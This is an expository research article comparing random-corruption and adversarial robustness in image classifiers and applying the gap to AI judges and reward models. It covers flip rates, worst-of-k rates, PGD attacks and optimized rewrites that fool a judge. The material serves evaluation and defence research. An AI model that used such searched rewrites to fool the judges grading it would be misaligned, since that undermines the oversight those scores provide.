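# The gap between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in image classifiers, as a precedent for AI judges

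## Two ways to test a classifier, and how they apply to an AI judge

A model's robustness is the degree to which its answers stay right when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Researchers test it either by damaging inputs at random or by a fixed recipe and counting how often the model still answers correctly, or by searching for a small change that makes that particular model go wrong. Image classifiers can do well on the first test and fail the second almost completely, a gap researchers have studied for more than a decade. AI judges, which are language models or classifiers that score, label or compare texts, now grade much of the output of other AI systems, and their developers mostly use the first test.

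### Preset damage: the corruption test

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of pixel brightness values, and returns one label, such as "frog" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. Engineers make one by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones people gave. They usually measure its success by accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly.

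Pictures in the world are often less clean than those in a test set, which tend to be undamaged. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set for measuring how much this difference hurts a classifier's performance. It applies 15 types of damage to the validation pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The types include several sorts of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions in all. A program generates the damage without consulting any classifier, and every classifier is tested on the same damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, since a network trained on them would appear more robust than it is.

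Corruption robustness is average accuracy on inputs with this kind of damage. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a picture, *y* for its right label, *D* for the source of test pictures and *C* for the set of corruptions. Then

$$A_{\text{corr}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

The formula averages over both corruptions and pictures, so a rare but severe failure barely changes the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich report errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions, such as fog, are harder than others, such as a change of brightness, and raw error rates would not be comparable. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, mislabelled 23.9% of clean pictures. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, its errors on corrupted pictures were 76.7% of AlexNet's.

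### The worst permitted change: the adversarial test

In the adversarial test the tester chooses the damage with the classifier at hand. The tester first fixes a perturbation budget, a limit on how far an input may move, usually written ε. A common choice is that no single pixel may change by more than ε. Adversarial robustness is accuracy when each picture receives the permitted change that hurts the model most:

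$$A_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

Here δ is the change added to the picture, and the term in braces counts 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, one bad δ among all the permitted ones sets the score of that picture to zero, however harmless the rest are. (There is a middle course. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) replaces the worst case with a tolerance for a small share of harmful changes.)

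Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the average over pictures. Read literally, this means adding the same δ to every picture. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it standard to put the worst case inside the average. Each picture then gets its own worst change, which makes the test much harder to pass.

Nobody can try every δ, so testers use gradient search, most often in the form of projected gradient descent. The search computes, for all pixels at once, whether brightening or darkening each one would raise the classifier's loss (a numerical measure of its error), and shifts every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If the picture has then left the budget, the search moves it back to the nearest permitted picture, and repeats from there. In symbols, one round is

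$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

with α the size of the step, *L* the loss and Π the move back inside the budget.

A successful search proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed search may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy. The corruption score, by contrast, is an ordinary average, so it becomes more precise with more samples.

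Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it, rather than limiting the size of the change in advance. Their search used L-BFGS, an older gradient-based optimizer. They got AlexNet to label photographs of quite different things as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

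To compare with random damage, they used small networks that read handwritten digits. They trained networks A and B, which have different layer sizes, on one half of the training digits and network C on the other half, then distorted the test digits. Distortion sizes in the table are standard deviations per pixel.

| Distortion of the test digits | Size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
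| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Chosen against A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Chosen against A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The error in the third row is 100% by construction, because the search continued until every digit was misclassified. But the distortion needed was small, and random noise of the same size raised A's error by only 0.2 percentage points. Even when noise about sixteen times larger, with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits hardly readable, 51% of them were still classified correctly. Random noise also doesn't explain the last two columns, where changes chosen to fool A raise the error of networks that weren't used in the search, though by much less than A's at the original size. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the harmful pictures lie in "pockets"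 that random sampling around a picture rarely hits.

### What an AI judge does

An AI judge grades answers in place of a human. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the two basic forms. In one, the model reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the other, it reads a single answer and scores it. The tester can supply a reference solution in either form. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, and it was far cheaper than human graders.

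A third form of AI judge returns a safety label. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) marks a user's request or a chatbot's response as safe, controversial or unsafe.

The fourth is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of responses so that the one people preferred gets the higher number. They then use these numbers to train another model or to select among its outputs. Even without an attacker, training a model to score highly is a search for whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

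In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) note that AI judges now assign benchmark scores, filter training data, supply rewards and help decide whether a model is fit to deploy. An unstable verdict in any of these roles affects whatever depends on it.

### Rewrites in place of perturbations

The text equivalent of a small change to a picture is a meaning-preserving rewrite, which should leave a sound judge's verdict unchanged. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other is a sentence naming sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than the prompt requests. The rewrite changes the prompt to ask for two species "that inhabit the sea", turns the first response into "Shark and dolphin." and rewords the second without changing its list. A judge that preferred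 the first response before the rewrite should still prefer it.

Testers can also keep the answer unchanged and reword the judge's instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this with safety policies in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, for instance replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from". In both cases, the criterion determines which versions count as equivalent. Ludwick and Hsiao point out, for example, that new formatting doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful but matters to whether it looks professional.

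Now the two image tests have direct counterparts. Let *J(x)* be the judge's verdict on item *x*. For a reward model the verdict can be which of two responses scores higher, which is the measure Wu and colleagues use, since a rewrite may fairly cost both responses a little for style. Let *Q* be a stated distribution of rewrites, and *T* one rewrite drawn from it. The flip rate is

$$F_Q(J)=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;T\sim Q}\big[J(T(x))\neq J(x)\big],$$

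the share of rewrites that change the verdict, averaged over items and rewrites. For the worst case, let 𝒯 be a stated set of rewrites. The quantity of interest is the share of items for which at least one member of the set changes the verdict:

$$W_{\mathcal T}(J)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{some }T\in\mathcal T\text{ gives }J(T(x))\neq J(x)\big].$$

When the set holds *k* rewrites per item, this is the worst-of-*k* flip rate.

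The flip rate, *F*, only loosely constrains the worst-of-*k* flip rate. Suppose a tester makes 50 rewrites of each of 1,000 items, and 1,000 of the 50,000 rewrites flip the verdict, so the flip rate is 2%. The worst-of-50 flip rate, which is the share of items with at least one flip, is also 2% if all the flips fall on the same 20 items, but 100% if each item has one flip. In general, the worst-of-*k* rate is between *F* and *k* times *F*, and narrowing that range requires looking at the results for individual items.

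Some published criteria fall between the two. Weng and colleagues require a flip rate below 5% for every kind of rewrite that their annotators certified as equivalent. This covers the worst kind of rewrite but not the worst case for each item, because they average over items before comparing kinds, as in the formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich printed. If three kinds of rewrite each flipped a different 4% of items, all three would meet the threshold, even though 12% of items would have at least one flip.

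Unlike an image classifier, which normally returns the same label for the same picture, a judge may change its verdict on an identical text. The rate at which it does so is its noise floor. Weng and colleagues measure this rate by running the same prompt three times at the setting meant to remove randomness, then subtract it from the flip rate. Two other test suites also account for this noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares a judge's agreement under rewording with its agreement with itself, and *MAWILE* (2026) reports flips on repetition and flips on rewriting as separate metrics.

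This correction matters much more for worst-of-*k* rates, because the chance of at least one random flip grows with *k*. If each repeat call has an independent 1% chance of departing from the first verdict, 50 repeats of the same text will produce at least one flip on about 40% of items. The fair baseline for a worst-of-50 result is therefore 50 identical repeats, since subtracting the ordinary 1% noise floor would leave most of the noise in.

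Most current tests of judges measure *F*. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a library in which one language model reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens responses and a second model checks the results. Every judge is then tested on the same set. These rewrites are model-agnostic, meaning that they are made without using the judge under test, just as ImageNet-C was made without using the classifier under test. The adversarial test corresponds to optimized rewrites, which a tester selects from many candidates based on the judge's verdicts. Wu and colleagues describe their rewrites as model-agnostic and expect targeted ones to do more damage.

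### Consistent is not the same as correct

Both image formulas count correct labels, while both judge formulas count changed verdicts. Nobody needs to know the correct verdict to run the judge tests, but a judge can pass by being wrong in the same way every time. It can also score worse for changing a wrong verdict to a correct one.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define a similar measure for images, perturbation robustness, as the probability that a slightly changed picture keeps its label, whether or not that label is correct. This equals one minus a flip rate. It did not track accuracy under corruption. Adding batch normalization, a standard modification, to the VGG-19 network improved that accuracy but made the labels less stable.

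Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that a judge's invariance does not constrain how well it notices changes that should matter. In the extreme case, a judge that returns the same verdict for everything is perfectly invariant but useless. They then tested seven judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. At a matched level of invariance, the judges kept their verdict on an average of 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators had confirmed should change it. A good judge must have a low flip rate, and even a low worst-of-*k* rate, but neither is evidence by itself that a judge is good.

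For both pictures and texts, an average flip rate of 2% is compatible with a worst-case rate anywhere from 2% to 100%. Other features of the image case may not carry over. A tester can change a picture by a tiny amount in any of thousands of directions and use the gradient to find a harmful one. A text changes by whole words and has to keep its meaning, and the tester often cannot see the judge's gradients. Whether a fact about the image gap applies to AI judges therefore depends on whether it relies on pixels or only on the difference between sampling changes at random and searching for the worst one.

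## Why surviving random noise does not rule out nearby errors

A classifier can correctly label 99% of the noisy copies of a picture and still fail when the picture is changed by less than a twentieth the size of the noise. Even a classifier with a flat boundary between its labels behaves this way, so the effect is not peculiar to neural networks. Random noise is spread across the thousands of directions in which a picture can change, so it moves the picture only a little in each, including the one that leads to the boundary.

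### A flat boundary

Treat a picture as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel. Each is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. A linear classifier adds up the pixel values with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, so the errors around a correctly labelled picture fill everything on the far side of a plane. (This assumes that the noise leaves the right label unchanged.)

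Let *r* be the distance from the picture to the plane, and let *w* be the direction that leads straight to it, written as a vector of length 1. Gaussian noise adds to every pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Call the whole list of added numbers *z*. Only the part of *z* that points along *w* brings the picture closer to the plane, and the classifier errs when that part, *w·z*, exceeds *r*. Now *w·z* is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Such a sum is again Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

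$$\mu=\Pr(w\cdot z>r)=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Solving for the distance gives

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign makes the result positive, since the inverse of Φ is negative for any error rate below one half.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. The inverse of Φ at 0.01 is about −2.33, so the nearest error lies at a distance of 2.33σ, or 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does. It is typically σ times the square root of the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error. If a picture had only three pixel values, typical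 noise would be 0.17 long, and the nearest error would be farther away than that.

So noise with a total length of 5.54 reaches only about 0.1 in any direction fixed in advance. A search that uses the direction can instead change every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight. These changes all add up, so if the weights are typical random numbers, changing each value by about 0.005 covers the distance of 0.23. A change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

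The same arithmetic explains why random noise had so little effect in Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment. The images have 784 pixels, so only about one twenty-eighth of the noise's length lies along the harmful direction.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved an early theorem of this kind for linear classifiers and illustrated it with a toy example. Each picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical pictures and darker by the same amount in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels. Random noise mostly cancels out in this sum, whereas slightly darkening every pixel of a vertical picture lowers the total enough to change the label. With 2,500 pixels,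 random noise had to be at least 15 times as large in Euclidean norm as the smallest label-changing perturbation before 1% of noisy copies changed label.

### Searches confined to a few directions

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyses the range between random noise and an unrestricted search for errors. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√*d* along *w*, the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. Reaching the boundary in a random direction therefore takes about √*d* times the shortest distance. For an ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 × 3 values, √*d* is nearly 400.

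Now pick *m* random directions and let the search combine them however it likes. The best combination has a component of about √(*m*/*d*) along *w*, so the nearest error it can find lies at

$$r_m\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r.$$

The factor is 1 when *m* equals *d*, because the search is then unrestricted, and only 10 when *m* is 1% of *d*. In the CIFAR-10 example, a search that could combine only 31 random patterns would find an error about 2.3 away, less than half the length of the noise that the classifier survives 99% of the time.

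Fawzi and colleagues also tested changes made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled across the picture. This restriction left about one in 228 of the dimensions along which the picture could vary. A faint mixture of these words still made a network label the picture "Pineapple", and people could not tell the altered picture from the original. Limiting the kinds of change therefore protects a classifier much less than one might expect, at least when the permitted changes combine freely, as patterns of pixels do. Rewordings of a text may not combine this way.

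For curved boundaries, the result requires the curvature times the distance *r* to be below roughly 0.2 × *m*/*d*, which is very strict when *m* is small. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at the point where it bends most tightly. They tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. At *m* equal to 1% of *d*, where the factor should be 10, the measured averages were 10.4 for two ImageNet networks, 10.5 for a digit network and 11.0 for a small CIFAR-10 network. The curvature condition is harder to check, because two-dimensional slices of the boundary can miss bends in other directions. In such slices, one network seemed flat enough for *m* down to a thousandth of *d*.

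The factor of √*d* does not require equal noise in every pixel either. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives it for sparse noise, rounding errors from coarse brightness scales, and noise that varies across the picture. The factor depends on how closely the noise lines up with *w*. If most of the noise falls along the few directions that the classifier relies on, the factor shrinks and random testing becomes a better guide to worst-case robustness. This alignment was weak when Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet pictures. For most pictures, the ratio of random to worst-case distance stayed between half and twice √*d*. The exceptions were pictures with a lot of white, where the ratio was higher.

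Much of the corruption test consists of fog, blur and changes of contrast. These are not added noise of this kind, so the formula cannot be used to convert a classifier's errors on them into a distance.

### What holds for every classifier

The distance formula can fail when the boundary bends. A weaker result holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its errors. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s that Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, set out and generalise. Again let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For any distance *t*,

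$$\Pr(\text{a noisy copy lies within } t \text{ of an error})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the errors fill one side of a plane. This flat boundary is the best case for the noisy copies, because any other shape that contains the same share of them, such as scattered bubbles or thin sheets, has at least as many other copies close to it.

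Setting *t* to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side one half, so at least half of the noisy copies have an error within the distance that the flat-boundary formula gives. With μ at 1% and σ at 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and about 95% lie within 0.40. A classifier can raise these limits only by making fewer errors in noise.

But the theorem applies only to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture at their centre. Imagine a classifier that is right about every point within 5.71 of the picture and wrong about every point farther out. About 1% of the noisy copies fall outside that sphere. Most of the others lie just inside it, typically about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. Yet the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error, too far for an adversarial test with a normal budget to find one.

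A similar theorem would apply to clean pictures if photographs were spread through space somewhat as Gaussian noise is. Several theorists had suggested this as the basic cause of adversarial errors. Prescott and colleagues estimated from the CIFAR-10 pictures how strong the effect could be. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they found that the spread of the data allows an imperfect classifier to have adversarial robustness above 93%. An earlier method had put the figure at about 82%. The calculation does not produce such a classifier, but it means that the geometry of the data does not force errors to lie close to clean pictures, so whether they do has to be measured.

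### How flat the boundaries of real networks are

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1. If the decision boundary is flat, that error should be 2.33σ away. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, with added noise, and adversarially, and ImageNet networks trained with and without added noise. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

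The paper's panda image, taken from ImageNet, shows both the prediction's success and a weakness. Noise at σ = 0.08 moved the image a distance of about 31, and the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the original image, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The half-space model describes the boundary with one other label, so an estimate based on one kind of error can miss a much closer error of another kind.

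Ford and colleagues also started the search from noisy copies, 1,000 for each picture, and compared the median distance to an error with the isoperimetric limit, the largest median distance possible for a classifier that errs equally often in noise. All five networks came close to this limit. The search can only overestimate a distance, so the true medians may be somewhat lower.

The flat-boundary model does not need the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed, because noise misses the errors 99% of the time even though they fill half of the space.

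*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence against the idea that nearby errors lie in isolated pockets. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the researchers looked for the nearest error, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through 50 directions. The distance to the error grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and in most cases the decision boundary also stayed close between these directions. For the normally trained network, the changes to the pictures became noticeable to the eye only after the fiftieth direction.

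However, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was curved at every point they measured. It bent towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others, and it bent more strongly within the harmful directions than within random ones. Much of the earlier evidence comes from slices in random directions, which therefore make the boundary look flatter than it is in the directions an attacker would use.

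They also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues' finding that the adversarially trained network fitted the flat-boundary formula worst. The two findings may describe different scales. Curvature describes the boundary at one point close to the picture, whereas the error rate in noise depends on how the classifier behaves many times farther away.

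There is one clear exception to the pattern. Ford and colleagues examined a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is black or white. Such a network can become robust simply by treating each pixel as fully black or fully white, which wipes out any small change to a pixel, and this one appears to have learned to do so. It resisted small worst-case changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary network:

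| Test on MNIST digits | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (black specks) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small warps of the image | 89.5% | 93.2% |

A hard threshold on every pixel produces a decision boundary with corners and steps, which is far from flat. The safe region around a clean digit can then be wide as measured by the adversarial test. No theorem rules this out, because the digit at the centre is clean. The link between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness is therefore a pattern among networks for natural photographs, and a classifier can be an exception to it.

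### How rare random errors would have to be

Even where the link holds, it is of little help in establishing safety by random testing. The table applies the flat-boundary formula to CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.1.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
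| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a billion makes errors ten million times rarer but moves the nearest error only 2.6 times farther away. At the lower rate, a tester would need about a billion noisy copies of a single picture to expect to see one error. Ford and colleagues give a more extreme example for ImageNet, using noise with σ = 0.6, which visibly ruins a picture. The error rate under that noise would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be at a distance of more than 5, and changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible.

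Actual error rates are nowhere near that. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues found that about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. By the formula, each of those pictures has an error within a distance of about 0.31. The errors were also spread over many pictures, so a few bad ones could not explain the average.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested how often random changes cause an error in pictures where a search has already found one. They first used the gradient to look for a small change to each picture that would cause an error. Where they found one, they drew 2,000 random changes with lengths up to a fixed multiple of that change's length. They then counted the pictures for which any of the 2,000 changed the label, which gives a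 worst-of-2,000 flip rate for random changes.

For binary classifiers on CIFAR-10, about 90% of test images were vulnerable to adversarial attack. Random perturbations up to twice as large as the adversarial perturbation changed the classification of 0.17% of those images. This rose to 2.6% for perturbations up to five times as large and 41% for those up to ten times as large. On ImageNet, which has larger images, 94% were vulnerable for ResNet-50 and 97% for VGG-19. Random perturbations up to ten times as large changed the classification of only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images, respectively.

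Sutton and colleagues also prove a limit for a flat boundary at distance *r*. When the random changes come evenly from a ball of radius *R* in *n* dimensions, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

This falls exponentially as the number of pixels grows, because Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise, and every added pixel leaves less of it for each direction. Ford and colleagues instead fix the noise per pixel, so the number of pixels drops out of their formula.

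The measured rates are low but far above this limit. For CIFAR-10 and changes up to ten times as long, the limit is about one flip in ten million draws, or one picture in 5,000 after 2,000 draws, but in the experiment 41% of pictures flipped. Either the boundaries bend enough to matter at that range, or the gradient search often missed the nearest error and so overstated *r*. Random sampling therefore works somewhat better on real networks than the theorem suggests, though it still missed more than 97% of the vulnerable ImageNet pictures.

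Noise tests can therefore reveal a nearby error but cannot rule one out. If a network with a nearly flat boundary fails on even one in a thousand noisy copies of a picture, a tester can conclude that an error lies close to the picture and estimate how close. But even if the network classifies all thousand correctly, the nearest error may be only slightly farther away.

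## What training image classifiers for one kind of robustness did for the other

Experiments since 2019 have found that training a network against either random damage or worst-case changes only partly protects it against the other, which suggests that the two don't expose exactly the same weakness. Most of the protection comes from adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes. Training on random damage gives a network almost no protection against worst-case changes. Adversarial training helps with noise and blur but makes fog and low contrast harder to cope with, so its effect on average corruption accuracy can be positive, negative or nil. Researchers have therefore called the two kinds of robustness independent or only weakly correlated. That is a fair description of the averages, but they combine large gains on some corruptions with large losses on others.

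Both kinds of training show the network altered pictures with their original labels. In data augmentation, a program alters the pictures without consulting the network. In adversarial training, it runs a gradient search against the network in its current state and trains on whatever the search finds. With *L* for the loss and *z* for random noise, the two methods try to make different quantities small:

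$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(x+z,y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

These are the training counterparts of the two tests.

### Training on random damage

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of ResNet-18, a small standard network, to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one copy on clean pictures only and another on clean pictures plus pictures altered by ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast. They trained others adversarially, one of them with projected gradient descent. The robustness score is accuracy on altered pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

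| Test | Clean training | Trained on ten perturbations | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten perturbations, mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gradient search on a different network | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Training on the ten perturbations removed most of the damage they did but almost none of the damage from the attacks. It didn't help even against a much weaker attack, in which the attacker had optimized the pictures for another network. The 0.97 also overstates how well the network handles perturbations in general, because the test used the same ones as the training. When Laugros and colleagues left one perturbation out of the training, the network handled it only slightly better than the ordinary network did.

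Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found somewhat more transfer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of that gain comes from noise corruptions that resemble the training noise, but accuracy on the remaining corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

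They then tried a method between random and adversarial training. A second network, the generator, learned to produce the noise distribution that fooled the classifier most, while the classifier learned to withstand it. The generator had to draw the noise for each pixel independently, so it could find the worst kind of noise but not the worst change to a particular picture. This training made the classifier very resistant to noise. For the median picture, the length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 39.0 to 136.7.

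It gained much less against an attack that searched for the worst change to each picture. The attack in this table could change each pixel value by at most 0.001.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 28.1% |
| Worst noise distribution | 75.7% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.5% |

The ten-point gain from noise training fits the geometry in the previous section, where making fewer errors in noise moves the decision boundary slightly farther from the image. But the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file and roughly a thirtieth of the 8/255 that researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10. Even so, the noise-trained networks lost more than 45 percentage points of accuracy, while the adversarially trained one lost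 two.

Training for corruption robustness gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had built for corruption robustness. Their accuracy was 83.5% and 80.4% on altered test sets, averaged over corruptions and newly collected photographs, but 1.00% and 0.16% under attack. The best adversarially trained network in the same comparison was a few points less accurate on the altered sets, at 76.0%, but scored 70.8% under attack.

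*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found the same asymmetry for small random changes. It covered 229 models across seven datasets, some trained adversarially and others with methods designed to resist random changes. In most cases adversarial training produced more robustness to both adversarial and random changes. The methods designed for random changes kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but were less robust to adversarial changes. The result doesn't extend to fog or a severe loss of contrast, which alter a picture much more than the random changes tested.

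### What adversarial training does to corruption accuracy

Laugros and colleagues found that the mean score on the ten perturbations was 0.85 after adversarial training. They concluded that adversarial and corruption robustness are independent, but their scores for the individual perturbations seem inconsistent with that.

| Perturbation | Clean training | Adversarially trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
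| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |

The mean stayed the same because gains on some corruptions nearly cancelled losses on others, so the result depends on which corruptions are included. Laugros and colleagues deliberately kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on one noise also helped with other noises, and the same was true of blurs. ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs. Counting the noise row three times and the blur row four times would turn the change of zero into a gain of about 0.05, and the same networks and attacks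 would have led to the conclusion that adversarial training helps. An AI judge's flip rate, averaged over several kinds of rewrite, also depends on which kinds the tester includes.

Ford and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two others, one adversarially trained and one trained on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength up to σ = 0.1. They tested all three on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, leaving out its Gaussian noise corruption.

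| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training each raised average accuracy across the corruptions. Noise training also improved resistance to small worst-case changes, though by less than adversarial training did. But both methods greatly reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was right 85.7% of the time, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the noise-trained one 19.4%.

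Ford and colleagues also used the connection to test published defences. They chose several that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences had made the gradient useless to the attacker without moving the errors any farther away, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that moves the boundary away from natural photographs should usually reduce errors in noise as well, so a lack of improvement is a warning sign. Passing this check does not show that a defence works, since noise training also passes it.

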